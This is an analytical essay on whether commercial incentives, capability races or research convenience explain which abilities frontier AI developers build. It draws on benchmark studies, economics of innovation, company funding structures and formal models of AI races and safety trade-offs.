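# Commercial incentives or capability races: what explains the direction of frontier AI development, and how to test it

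## What has to be explained

Frontier AI developers are the organisations that train models at or near the highest capability available at the time. In late 2026 only a handful of companies qualify. Their general-purpose models can draft a contract, fix a bug or plan a project, but the companies have worked much harder on some of these abilities than on others. The direction of development means which capabilities receive effort and which do not. Some accounts attribute it to customers and investors, others to a race to be first, and others to researchers building on whatever already works.

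The unevenness is easiest to see in benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to score and compare models. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) matched the tasks in 43 benchmarks for AI agents to occupations in a US government catalogue of jobs. Agents are models that act over many steps, for instance by running code or clicking through a website. The tasks cluster heavily in computing and mathematics, and most of those are programming, although computing and mathematical occupations make up only 7.6% of US employment. Management accounts for 1.4% of the benchmark examples and legal work for 0.3%.

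Wang and colleagues had a language model label each occupation's tasks as digital or physical, and it labeled 88% of management work and 70% of legal work as digital. So the gap isn't explained by managers and lawyers working away from a computer, where a software agent is no use. Pay doesn't explain it either. When Wang's team multiplied salaries by the number of workers, management was the most notable example of a valuable field with little coverage.

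A count of benchmarks is only a proxy for what developers do, because academics write many benchmarks and the count excludes companies' private training material. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, got more direct evidence about training by interviewing 18 people at AI developers and at the firms that sell them training tasks. The interviewees described much the same order, with mathematics and code first, and said code remains a major source of demand. They also described fast growth in office tasks, such as filing expense reports, updating customer records and building spreadsheets.

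The neglect of other work is relative and shrinking. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, review three recent benchmarks of paid digital work other than coding, and *JobBench* (2026) cites another with expert-written marking criteria for legal and financial reasoning. AI companies have also started to offer products for lawyers. Colliander (2026), in *OpenAI utmanar Google*, relayed a report that OpenAI was planning to connect ChatGPT to law firms' software, weeks after a Google launch aimed at the same firms, and Anthropic's *Introducing artifacts for legal work with Claude* (2026) announced tools for legal teams in October. These launches are limited evidence of a shift in model development, because a company can connect an existing model to legal software without training it to be better at law. An explanation still has to account for why programming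 and mathematics came first and why programming, at least, still gets so much more attention.

### Why this capability and not that one?

An explanation of the direction of AI development has to show why companies worked on some capabilities before others. Companies probably develop AI because they expect to make money, they don't want to fall behind, and their researchers find the work interesting. But these reasons would apply equally if the same companies had started with contract law and left programming for later.

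It is more useful to ask why developers build programming agents *rather than* legal agents, which philosophers call a contrastive question. A good answer has to name something that is true of programming but less true, or not true, of law. Profit is a good answer only if someone shows that programming earns a developer more than law would. Competition explains why a company follows its rivals, but not why the rivals picked programming in the first place. Wang and colleagues suggest that researchers favour tasks that are simple to state and whose answers are easy to check. They call this "methodological convenience", and it is a candidate explanation because it does distinguish programming from law.

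Even that answer explains only some contrasts. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees thought that mathematics might be shrinking as a share of training tasks, although mathematical answers are as easy to check as before. Another said this was because practice on mathematics carries over less well to other abilities. "Why mathematics rather than law?" and "why code rather than mathematics?" may well have different answers, so we should not expect one explanation to fit every comparison.

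### Direction, speed and release

People often confuse the direction of frontier AI development with how fast models improve, or with when and to whom a developer releases a finished model.

The speed of AI development needs to be explained separately from its direction. Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI's computing capacity grew roughly 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025. Such growth explains much of why models improved so quickly, but little about what they got better at, since the same chips could have trained a model on legal drafting or on video.

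Release decisions are similarly misleading. Suppose a company launches a model a month early because a rival is about to announce one. That is good evidence that rivalry affects timing, but it can't explain why both models were already strong at programming before either company picked a date. Much of the everyday evidence for an AI "race" is of this kind.

The three questions overlap in places. A company that slows work on one dangerous capability but continues the rest has changed its direction as well as its speed. A company that trains models to do AI research has chosen that direction largely to develop AI faster.

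### What developers have to allocate

The direction of frontier AI development is a matter of how developers allocate scarce resources, chiefly skilled people and computing power. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its computing power in 2025 roughly evenly between research compute, which is used for experiments and for training models, and inference, which is the running of trained models to answer requests. Research had a larger share the year before. Users' requests largely determine what the computing power for inference does on a given day, so research compute is better evidence of a developer's own priorities.

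Much of that research now relies on a method that suits some subjects better than others. Barber and Denain describe it this way: the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to use the strategies that scored well. The method needs many tasks, so the grader usually has to be automatic. When a computer can check the result by itself, the score is called a verifiable reward.

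Fixing a bug is the standard example. The developer takes a real software project with some failing tests, asks the model to repair the code, and runs the tests again. If they pass, the model receives a reward, and no person has to read the code. The check is cheap and fairly objective, but one of Barber and Denain's interviewees pointed out that some solutions that pass the tests are much better engineered than others. A legal memo has no such tests, but a developer can have a second model grade it against a written list of criteria. The quality of the training then depends on how good the criteria and the grader are.

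### Five capabilities to compare

Five capabilities serve as test cases for the competing explanations:

- Programming agents write, run and repair software over many steps with little supervision. OpenAI's agent Codex had 1.6 million weekly users by February 2026, according to the company's announcement *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026).
- Research mathematics means proving results that nobody has proved before, as opposed to solving exam problems with known answers. Several developers have pushed hard into it.
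- Video generation turns a written description into moving pictures. OpenAI built a well-known video product, Sora, and then closed it.
- Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do the work of building better AI systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives an early ingredient as an example: on a test of whether a model can rerun the code behind a published paper and reproduce its results, success went from about 20% in 2024 to near the test's ceiling fifteen months later.
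- Cheaper models of fixed quality do the same work as an existing model for less money. A close real case is Claude Opus 5.5, which cut customers' cost per task by 40% compared with Opus 5, according to the Anthropic filing that Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, reports on.

Programming is probably the least informative of the five because almost any explanation predicts it. Companies pay for it, it helps developers build the next model, and a computer can check it. The other four are more useful because each lacks at least one of these features. A new theorem can be checked but has few obvious buyers. Video has an enormous potential audience, but there is no pass-or-fail test for a clip. Customers like a cheaper model even if it sets no capability record.

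### The developers and who pays for them

Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing power at the end of 2025 were OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and xAI (which Epoch AI now lists as SpaceXAI). Their computing power ranged from the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at OpenAI to about 0.6 million at xAI. The estimates are uncertain enough that Google DeepMind may have led.

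OpenAI depends on outside investors. In February 2026 it announced $110 billion in new investment, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from the chipmaker Nvidia and the Japanese group SoftBank. By October SoftBank had paid its part in full and held about 13% of the company, according to 每经网's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026). Microsoft, an earlier backer, originally traded computing power for a share of profits, as Siegler recounts in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* (2026). A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the commercial business, and none of these investors does. The Foundation also has a large stake of its own, valued at about $167 billion in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

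Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives Amazon's stake as 14.6% and Google's as 13.4%, all in non-voting shares. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the sale, a company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. A separate trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects a majority of the board.

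At both OpenAI and Anthropic, the largest outside funders cannot simply vote for a change of direction. If investors shape what these companies build, they probably do it mostly through the companies' need to raise more money.

The other three are part of larger firms. Google and Meta fund their laboratories from their own businesses, mainly advertising, and the laboratories share the parent company's chips with other users. Epoch AI's best guess in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) is that Google DeepMind gets slightly under half of Google's computing power and that the rest goes to cloud customers, recommendation systems and other uses. xAI is part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, and it has rented an entire data centre to Anthropic, a direct rival.

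That sort of entanglement is common. Lichtenberg quotes Anthropic as saying that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors." Google may invest in Anthropic to earn a financial return, to gain a customer for its chips, or to insure itself in case its own models fall behind, and the payment alone doesn't show which.

Chinese developers also belong on the list, at least for comparing how companies with different backing behave. Epoch AI judges that models anyone can download and run, such as DeepSeek's, are not too far behind the leaders in quality. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, while Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, is an e-commerce and cloud company.

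### Three explanations and an ambiguous word

The commercial explanation is that developers choose which capabilities to build based on expected revenue, lower costs and investors' demands. The race explanation is that they build whatever keeps them level with or ahead of their rivals, because being first is itself very valuable. The research explanation is that they build what follows most naturally from existing methods, measures and researchers' interests.

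In the race explanation, the prize is often artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Several developers say AGI is their goal. A company that expects whoever builds AGI first to gain a decisive and lasting advantage has a reason to work on whatever leads to it soonest, including things no customer has asked for.

All three explanations leave room for competition between developers, but the word causes confusion because it can mean two things. It can mean rivalry for customers, in which a company improves its product because buyers would otherwise go elsewhere, and this belongs to the commercial explanation. It can also mean rivalry to be first, in which the advantage comes from reaching a capability before others do. A rough test to distinguish them is whether a developer would still want the capability if nobody would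 ever pay for it directly.

"Race" has the same double meaning in practice. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, argues that Anthropic and Google have pulled ahead of OpenAI, mostly citing evidence about sales to businesses, operating losses and access to capital. This race is a market competition, so someone who holds the commercial explanation could accept the whole argument.

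Commercial rivalry and the capability race sometimes overlap. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", or getting AI to improve AI, and reports Anthropic's claim that its business will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. This is one commentator's summary of a long filing, and a filing is partly a sales document. If taken at face value, though, the claim implies that Anthropic wants automated AI research both to keep its customers and to avoid being overtaken. Its investment in that research alone therefore supports the commercial and race explanations about equally.

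## The commercial explanation: customers, costs and investors

The commercial explanation can be right even if some AI researchers don't care about money, as long as customers, costs and investors make work on some capabilities more financially rewarding than work on others. The claim about customers has the longest history, because economists tested it on other technologies decades before companies sold chatbots.

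### Invention follows markets

Existing knowledge always makes more inventions possible than anyone attempts. In *Changes in Industry and in the State of Knowledge* (1962), the economist Jacob Schmookler hypothesized that people choose which ones to attempt mainly by weighing expected costs against expected benefits.

His clearest case was American railroads. He compared patents on railroad equipment with investment in railroads and with railroad share prices, which he used as a measure of expected profit. Over about a century, all three rose and fell together. Share prices reached their all-time high in 1908, investment in 1911 and patents in 1912. Patents usually peaked or bottomed out one to three years after investment did, and much of that lag was the time the patent office took to grant them. So waves of invention probably did not cause the waves of investment. When road transport began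 to take the railroads' business, both investors and inventors moved away from railroads.

Schmookler also found that scientific discoveries had no obvious role in triggering important inventions in the four industries he studied. Some inventions, especially in oil refining and papermaking, did depend on earlier advances in chemistry. He called all these findings tentative.

Later tests found the same relationship, but it was weaker. Scherer (1982), in *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention*, reports that when Schmookler compared up to 23 industries, differences in investment accounted for 85% to 92% of the variation in patents on equipment for those industries. Scherer repeated the comparison with patents from 443 large companies and a full set of 245 manufacturing industries. The figure was about 54% for equipment and between 15% and 20% for industrial materials. Some industries also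 had richer technical knowledge to draw on, which affected where inventions came from.

These studies support the idea that markets steer invention. They provide less evidence about how strongly markets steer AI, because a patented locomotive part serves one industry, whereas a developer can sell the same model to programmers and lawyers.

### Comparing the profit from two kinds of tool

Acemoglu (2002), in *Directed Technical Change*, gives the idea a mathematical form. Suppose a company could invent either a new tool for programmers or a new tool for lawyers. If prices are stable over time, the theory gives the relative profit from the two as

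$$\frac{V_S}{V_L} = \left(\frac{p_S}{p_L}\right)^{1/\beta} \times \frac{n_S}{n_L}$$

Here $V_S$ and $V_L$ are the total future profits from the software tool and the legal tool, $p_S$ and $p_L$ are the prices of the software and legal work that the tools help to produce, and $n_S$ and $n_L$ are the numbers of workers who would use them. The number $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1, and is lower when output depends more on tools and less on workers. The part of the formula with prices is the price effect, which means that a tool is worth more if it helps to produce something expensive. The part with workers is the market-size effect, which means that a tool is worth more if more people can use it.

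As an invented example, suppose there are three times as many programmers as lawyers, software work sells for 80% of the price of legal work, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The relative profit is $0.8^2 \times 3 = 1.92$, so the programming tool earns almost twice as much as the legal tool. If programming tools then make software so plentiful that its price falls to half that of legal work, the relative profit becomes $0.5^2 \times 3 = 0.75$, and the legal tool earns more.

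A large workforce therefore doesn't guarantee a profitable market, because more workers also produce more output and push its price down. Whether the larger market outweighs the lower price depends on how easily the economy can replace one kind of work with the other, measured by the elasticity of substitution. With existing tools held fixed and an elasticity of 2, tripling the number of programmers makes programming tools about 1.7 times as profitable relative to legal tools. With an elasticity of 0.5, their relative profit falls to a third of what it was. The lower figure may be closer to the truth, because software is a poor substitute for legal advice.

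An equivalent form of the theory is easier to compare with data. The profit from a new tool is proportional to the total wages of the workers who would use it, divided by the number of tools they already have. Profits should therefore be highest where the wage bill is large and tools are few. Yet Wang and colleagues found few benchmarks for management despite its large wage bill, which a purely demand-based account of AI does not easily explain.

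The usual answer is that tools for managers are harder to build. In the theory, companies compare profits per dollar of research, so a legal tool that costs twice as much to invent would lose to a programming tool even in the second example above ($0.75 \times 2 = 1.5$). This is reasonable, but it depends on which tools existing methods make cheap to build, which is the main idea of the research explanation. Acemoglu's theory is also about tools that people work with, so it fits a programming assistant better than an agent that does the whole job.

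### Which customers developers serve

Geoffrey Gertz and Emily Kilcrease apply similar reasoning to AI companies in *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They distinguish four markets: businesses, consumers, governments, and a developer's own internal use. Businesses pay high prices for tailored products. Consumers bring in money through advertising and small subscriptions, so developers design consumer products for large audiences and frequent use. Governments want many of the same things as businesses but tolerate unpredictable systems even less. Internal use includes writing code for the next model, targeting advertisements better, and even picking stocks.

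Gertz and Kilcrease expect AI companies to change their technical plans to suit the customers they intend to serve. They also expect companies in the most lucrative markets to have more influence over the whole field, because they will earn more. This second mechanism matters because it doesn't require anyone to plan for profit. If five laboratories each followed their own curiosity and only one happened to build something businesses wanted, that one could afford the most chips for its next model.

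People in the industry generally expect businesses to be the largest source of revenue, according to CNAS. Anthropic already earns most of its revenue from businesses, and OpenAI projects that they will supply about 40% of its revenue by 2030. Businesses currently use AI mostly for software engineering and back-office work such as IT support. This gives developers a good commercial reason to keep improving programming agents.

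The commercial explanation is weaker as an account of how these products started. CNAS notes that the success of ChatGPT and of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, apparently surprised the companies that made them. If Anthropic didn't foresee how well Claude Code would sell, expected sales on that scale can't have been the reason for building it, but they can still explain why the company later invested so much more in it.

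### Cheaper models and cheaper labour

Developers have their own reasons to want cheaper inference. Inference took up roughly half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025. If a company in that position cuts the computing needed for each request by 20%, it frees a tenth of its total capacity for research or new customers. So it has reason to develop smaller models that match larger ones, or methods that reach an answer in fewer steps.

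Competition for customers strengthens this incentive. CNAS reports that the price users pay for inference has stayed fairly steady while models have improved dramatically, so the price for a given quality has dropped sharply. Within a few months of a model's release, a better one appears and a free one roughly matches it. A developer that can't charge more for long can still protect its margin by cutting costs.

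Costs can also push a developer away from a capability. Sora, OpenAI's video app, became popular quickly, but CNAS says the computing needed to run it cost more than the app could earn.

Customers are concerned with a different cost, wages. An assistant that answers questions saves an employee some time, but the employer saves money only if it can use that time or employ fewer people. An agent that finishes the whole task replaces paid hours more directly, so the employer may pay more for it. This gives developers a reason to train models to work longer with less supervision, and to test them on whole tasks instead of isolated questions.

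In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that this pressure has gone too far. They think companies put too much effort into replacing workers through automation and too little into tools that make workers more useful. They blame both managers' focus on cutting labour costs and a belief within the AI field that machines should match or outdo people. That belief isn't a commercial motive, so their argument only partly supports the commercial explanation.

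Their word "bias" also implies a judgment about what would be better for society. Acemoglu's separate paper *Distorted Innovation* (2023) argues that competing companies and scientists are best placed to experiment with new methods, but that markets can still systematically distort the direction of technology. Someone could accept that profit steers AI towards automation but deny that this is a distortion. An automation bias also explains why developers build agents instead of assistants much better than why they build programming agents instead of legal ones, since employers also want to spend less on lawyers.

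### How investors change priorities

OpenAI is the best-documented case of investors changing an AI company's priorities. In 2019 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had "no current plans to make revenue." *AI Generated Business* (Merchant, 2024) traces what happened next. The report was written for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry.

OpenAI's leaders concluded in 2017 that AGI would take far more computing power than donations could buy. In March 2019 they created a "capped-profit" company, which could offer investors a limited return. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. When OpenAI announced the deal, it said that the obvious way to cover its costs was to build a product, but that this "would mean changing our focus," so it planned to license its technology instead. By the end of 2023 it was selling ChatGPT subscriptions, paid access for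 software developers and a version for large companies.

This is fairly strong evidence that the need for money changed what OpenAI worked on, because the company predicted the effect before it happened. It is weaker evidence about particular capabilities. Under the expanded 2023 deal, as Merchant describes it, Microsoft pledged another $10 billion in exchange for a share of OpenAI's sales and the right to use OpenAI's technology in its own products. Much of the money was reportedly credit for Microsoft's cloud computing service. Such terms favour capabilities that many people will pay for and that fit into office software, but they don't obviously favour writing code over drafting contracts.

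A stock-market listing adds pressure to show a path to profit. When CNAS was writing in the spring of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to list, and documents for investors projected profits from 2030 for OpenAI and 2028 for Anthropic. Gertz and Kilcrease think this made the question of where lasting profits would come from more urgent. A research project with no expected customers is harder to defend to shareholders who have seen such a projection. This pressure could help explain which projects companies cut or expanded in 2026, but not why programming was ahead years earlier.

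Investors don't always want what current customers want. They have funded large losses for years in the hope of enormous returns later. An investor who expects AGI to be the most valuable product ever made may pay for work that no current customer has requested.

### AGI as a way to raise money

Merchant goes further, arguing that talk of AGI is itself partly a way to raise money. According to his timeline, OpenAI used the term most when it needed funds or attention. It put AGI at the centre of its charter in April 2018, shortly after announcing that Elon Musk, a major donor, was leaving. It mentioned AGI again in the 2019 Microsoft announcement. In July 2024, when investors had begun to doubt that AI would repay its costs, OpenAI introduced a five-level scale of progress towards human-level AI and planned to share it with investors.

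Merchant thinks the idea of AGI also helps sell software. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is close to what an employer hoping to cut its wage bill would want to buy. He accepts that many people at the company sincerely believe in AGI and its dangers, but says the idea works as marketing either way.

The timeline is suggestive, but Merchant selected the events and didn't count how often OpenAI mentioned AGI in between. One of his own examples, the January 2023 announcement of the $10 billion Microsoft deal, fits poorly because it didn't explicitly mention AGI. He explains that ChatGPT was already growing rapidly, so OpenAI had less need for the idea. That may be right, but it makes the pattern harder to test.

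Even so, his argument weakens one common piece of evidence for the race explanation. If companies have a financial reason to say that they are pursuing AGI, their saying so isn't a reliable guide to why they choose particular projects. If he is right, some apparently unprofitable research may also have a commercial purpose. A company that raises money on the promise of AGI needs to show progress, and proving a famous theorem might impress investors even if nobody would pay for the proof.

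### Predictions for the five capabilities

The commercial explanation is useful only if it predicts some patterns of effort and not others. The table gives its predictions for the five test cases, along with findings that would count against it.

| Capability | What the commercial explanation predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Programming agents | Heavy investment that follows business customers' spending and needs | Developers favour programming skills that customers don't need over ones they ask for |
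| Research mathematics | Modest investment, unless it impresses investors or improves products that sell | Large, lasting investment with little publicity and no expected benefit to products |
| Video generation | Investment while expected revenue exceeds computing costs, then cuts | A developer keeps funding it at a loss with no plausible route to revenue |
| Automated AI research | Investment in proportion to expected savings and better products | A developer gives up profitable sales to fund it without expecting the money back |
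| Cheaper models of fixed quality | Sustained research effort, even without capability records | Developers neglect cost and put nearly all their effort into the most capable model |

Cheaper models are probably the best test of the five. Lower costs are valuable to any company with many customers, but they don't by themselves get a developer to a new capability first. The prediction for mathematics is much less firm, because publicity and benefits to other products are hard to measure.

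### Is "demand" too vague to test?

This difficulty is old. *The influence of market demand upon innovation* (Mowery and Rosenberg, 1979) reviewed the studies that had made demand look like the dominant influence on innovation, and found that most of them defined "demand factors" so broadly that they included influences that belonged elsewhere. Economists normally use "demand" more narrowly, to mean how much buyers would purchase at each price. The studies also examined quite different things, some closer to commercial success than to invention. Mowery and Rosenberg concluded that both demand and the supply of technical knowledge are crucial, and that researchers had been preoccupied with only one of them.

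The criticism applies easily to AI. CNAS counts a developer's internal use of its own models as a market, even though nobody buys anything. If internal use counts as demand, then demand can explain automated AI research whatever the company's reasons for doing it. Another example is the "adult mode" that OpenAI reportedly planned for ChatGPT and then shelved in March 2026. CNAS thinks erotica could be a very lucrative market. A supporter of the commercial explanation could attribute the plan to consumers' demand and the reversal to the caution of business customers, and so would have had an answer whatever OpenAI did. ("Profit" can stretch in the same way.)

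The best reply is to measure demand separately from the innovation it is supposed to explain. Acemoglu and Linn's *Market Size in Innovation* did this for medicines, using changes in the age of the US population. An ageing population increases the number of potential buyers for some drugs, and drug companies' research didn't cause the ageing. The paper found that a 1% increase in the potential market for a category of drugs led to 4% to 6% more new drugs in that category.

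The size of the effect is uncertain. *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (Dubois, De Mouzon and colleagues) found that a 1% larger market led to only about 0.25% more drugs with new active ingredients. Acemoglu and Linn's higher estimate also included generic copies, which may explain part of the gap. Both estimates are positive, as the demand theory requires, but the lower one is a better guide to invention as opposed to sales of existing drugs.

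Demand seems to have less influence on earlier or more fundamental work. Medicare Part D, a US programme that helps older people pay for medicines, enlarged the market for some drugs. *Market Size and Research Evidence from the Pharmaceutical Industry* (Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins) found no causal effect of market size on biomedical research over the following decade. *Demand-pull, technology-push, and government-led incentives for non-incremental technical change* (Nemet, 2009) found that the most important wind-power patents became much rarer just as government policy was creating a multi-billion-dollar market.

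So the reply works, but it narrows the commercial explanation. If AI resembles medicines and wind power, demand should explain finished products and gradual improvements, such as programming agents and cheaper models, better than it explains new training methods. To test this, researchers would need to know what customers were paying for, or had said they would pay for, before a developer chose what to train.

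### Would a planned economy build the same AI?

Another objection is that people would build powerful AI under any economic system. Some people raised it in replies to the journalist Garrison Lovely, who wrote a cover story on AI for the socialist magazine *Jacobin*. Lovely described obedient AGI as capitalists' dream worker, with no wages and no union, and summed up the conflict over AI as "capitalism versus humanity."

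One reader answered that the Soviet Union wasn't capitalist but put tremendous resources into nuclear weapons, biological weapons and space technology. The reader added that China's government sets many of its AI industry's priorities for reasons of security, control and growth. The philosopher David Chalmers had told Lovely in an interview that socialist societies would also feel strong pressure to build AGI.

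Another reader thought the profit motive still made a difference, because companies buy huge numbers of chips expecting to profit from owning them, whereas officials in a planned economy would personally gain little from the same decision. The first reader agreed that capitalism probably speeds AI up, but doubted that it does so by much. Lovely replied that the essay described the world as it is, in which the leading laboratories are all corporations. A company can gain a lot from automation and leave others to bear the risks, while a government also has to worry about stability and public support.

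Lovely's reply is right, because profit can be the reason OpenAI builds something even if a Soviet ministry would have built it for another reason. But the objection refutes the stronger claim that AGI development would stop if the profit motive disappeared.

It also has more to do with whether and how quickly societies would build AGI than with which capabilities they would choose along the way. On the choice of capabilities, the Soviet example slightly supports the commercial explanation. Soviet planners excelled at rockets and weapons, which the state wanted, but were notoriously poor at consumer goods. Lovely had also seen, but not closely examined, claims that China's leaders care less about AGI than about narrower uses of AI such as facial recognition. If those claims are true, having a different funder has already led AI development in a different direction.

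## The race explanation: competition to be first

According to the race explanation, competition to be first plays the central role in the direction of frontier AI development. Soviet planners faced the same kind of competition with a rival, even though they had no customers to win over.

### What makes a contest a race

In a race, the reward depends on who arrives first. IPWatchdog's *How Patent Races Impact Innovation* (2020) gives the example of the telephone, for which Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray submitted rival patent applications on the same day. Bell won the patent and built a successful company, while Gray is now largely forgotten. Two restaurants on the same street also compete, but the second to open can still do good business.

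When order matters this much, each competitor's effort changes what the others should do. Glenn Loury's 1979 model is one of the earliest formal versions of this idea. Each company decides once how much to invest, more investment makes an early discovery more likely, and the first to succeed takes the prize. Suppose two companies each have a 2% chance of making the discovery in any given month, so they are equally likely to win. If one invests more and raises its monthly chance to 4%, it will win about two times out of three. The other company's chance of winning falls from a half to about a third, even though its own investment hasn't changed.

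Part of what a company gains by spending more therefore comes at its rivals' expense. The general conclusion of this literature, according to *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021), is that too many companies enter the race and competition eats up the profit from winning.

Companies in Loury's model never react to each other's progress, but in later models they can see who is ahead. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) found that the leader tries harder than the follower, and that effort increases as the gap between them narrows. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) showed that even a tiny head start makes the follower give up if the leader can make sure of staying ahead until the end. If the follower has a chance of jumping ahead, it competes vigorously. People seem to behave somewhat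 like this. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025), average effort was highest when the players were tied.

Rivalry doesn't always make every developer try harder. Two AI developers that are close together should both spend heavily, while a third that is far behind may sensibly stop competing for the lead. This makes the theory hard to test without first measuring the gap between developers. A company that stops competing might have decided it was too far behind, or it might just have run out of money.

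### A race to build AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) applied this kind of reasoning to AI. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and a team can get there sooner by neglecting safety. Each team has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest $c - s$ wins. Its AI works as intended with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

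A team scores 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and $1 - e$ if another team's AI works. Armstrong and colleagues call $e$ "enmity". At $e = 0$ a team doesn't care who wins, and at $e = 1$ it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are $n$ teams, and none of them knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning goes up by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth $s \times e$. But the team would have won anyway with probability $1/n$, and in those cases it has added $\varepsilon$ to the risk of disaster for nothing. The gain and the loss balance when

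$$s = \frac{\mu}{e\,n}$$

or at full safety, if this formula gives more than 1. With $\mu = 1$ and $e = 1$, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and so run a 50% risk of disaster. Five teams run an 80% risk. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take no risk at all. Information can make things worse: if each of the two hostile teams learns its own capability but not the other's, the risk rises from 50% to about 67%, because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks to compensate.

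These figures illustrate the logic and aren't forecasts. Enmity is the most useful part of the model for explaining why developers race, because it covers reasons for wanting to beat a rival that are unrelated to sales.

### What a developer could win

A developer could be racing for market leadership. If the first company to reach a new capability gains customers and keeps them, being first is worth money, so the race explanation overlaps with the commercial one. But leads in AI have so far lasted only a few months, as CNAS noted. A developer racing for market leadership must believe either that a lead of a few months is worth a lot or that some future lead will last much longer.

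Another prize is national power. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival state seemed unacceptable. The size of this prize is uncertain, and the incentive to race depends on it. In the two-country model of *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a country that wins safely scores 1 and one that loses safely scores $1 - W$, where $W$ is the size of the winner's advantage. If $W$ is close to 0, losing safely is almost as good as winning safely, so neither country has much reason to take risks to finish first. A company may share its government's aims out of conviction or because the government pays it. Only the first motive is clearly separate from the commercial explanation.

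Researchers and founders may also want status. Bell, for example, gained fame as well as the patent. People can gain status from achievements that nobody would buy, such as proving a famous theorem, so this motive could help explain why AI labs work on research mathematics. However, it is difficult to tell whether a lab is seeking status or publicity to attract investors.

Finally, a developer that believes it would handle AGI more safely than its rivals has a reason to build it first, even if it thinks AGI is very dangerous and expects no profit. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, describes the familiar argument that "if we don't build it, then they will" and disputes the usual picture of the race behind it. Several developers can each believe they are the safest, but at most one can be right. The belief is also convenient for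 a company that wants to build AGI for other reasons, so stating it is weak evidence of a developer's motives.

Different prizes should lead to somewhat different choices. A developer racing for customers should favour abilities that customers notice, and one racing for national power should favour military and intelligence uses. A developer racing for status should favour visible milestones. One that wants AGI in safe hands should work on whatever leads to AGI soonest, and also on safety research.

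### How much of the speed comes from the contest?

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) tries to work out how much competition speeds up developers. The model covers a future "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Three identical developers divide their computing power between serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and safety research.

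When the three race, 45% of computing power goes to customers, 50% to capability research and 5% to safety. The takeoff period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. Gan compares this with a common rule that sets one research share for everybody, chosen to maximize the developers' joint payoff. The share falls to 0.06%, the period lasts 69 months, and the risk falls to 6%. (Such a tiny share is enough to finish because total computing power doubles every six months.)

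Delay helps because it gives safety research more time. At the racing speed, one extra month would reduce the danger by 8.3%, in a measure that adds up the danger of each month and isn't quite the same as percentage points of risk. Gan then asks why a developer would refuse such a good bargain, and the model allows three reasons:

- Discounting: a developer would rather have its reward sooner, which makes a month worth 0.25%.
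- The contest: arriving a month earlier improves its odds of winning the prize, which is worth another 2.5%.
- Shared risk: with three developers, each counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. It therefore keeps speeding up until the danger per month saved is three times its private gain.

Three times 2.75% is 8.25%, about the 8.3% that Gan set out to explain. Without the contest, discounting and shared risk account for only 0.75%, so the contest adds the other 7.5%.

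It would be easy to conclude that the contest explains nearly all of the race. But the effect of removing it depends on whether shared risk is still there, as Gan's results show:

| What Gan removes | Share of computing power for capability research | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 75% |
| The contest | 0.33% | 12% |
| Shared risk | 3.1% | 33% |
| Both, through a common rule | 0.06% | 6% |

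If Gan removes the contest first, the risk falls from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the total drop to the level under the common rule. If Gan removes shared risk first, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39% of the total drop. The contest's average share is 65%. The two causes multiply each other, because counting a third of the danger also triples the effect of the prize, from 2.5% to 7.5%. Neither cause alone produces close to 50% research. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest's share is 69% when Gan removes it first, 20% when Gan removes it second, and 44% on average.

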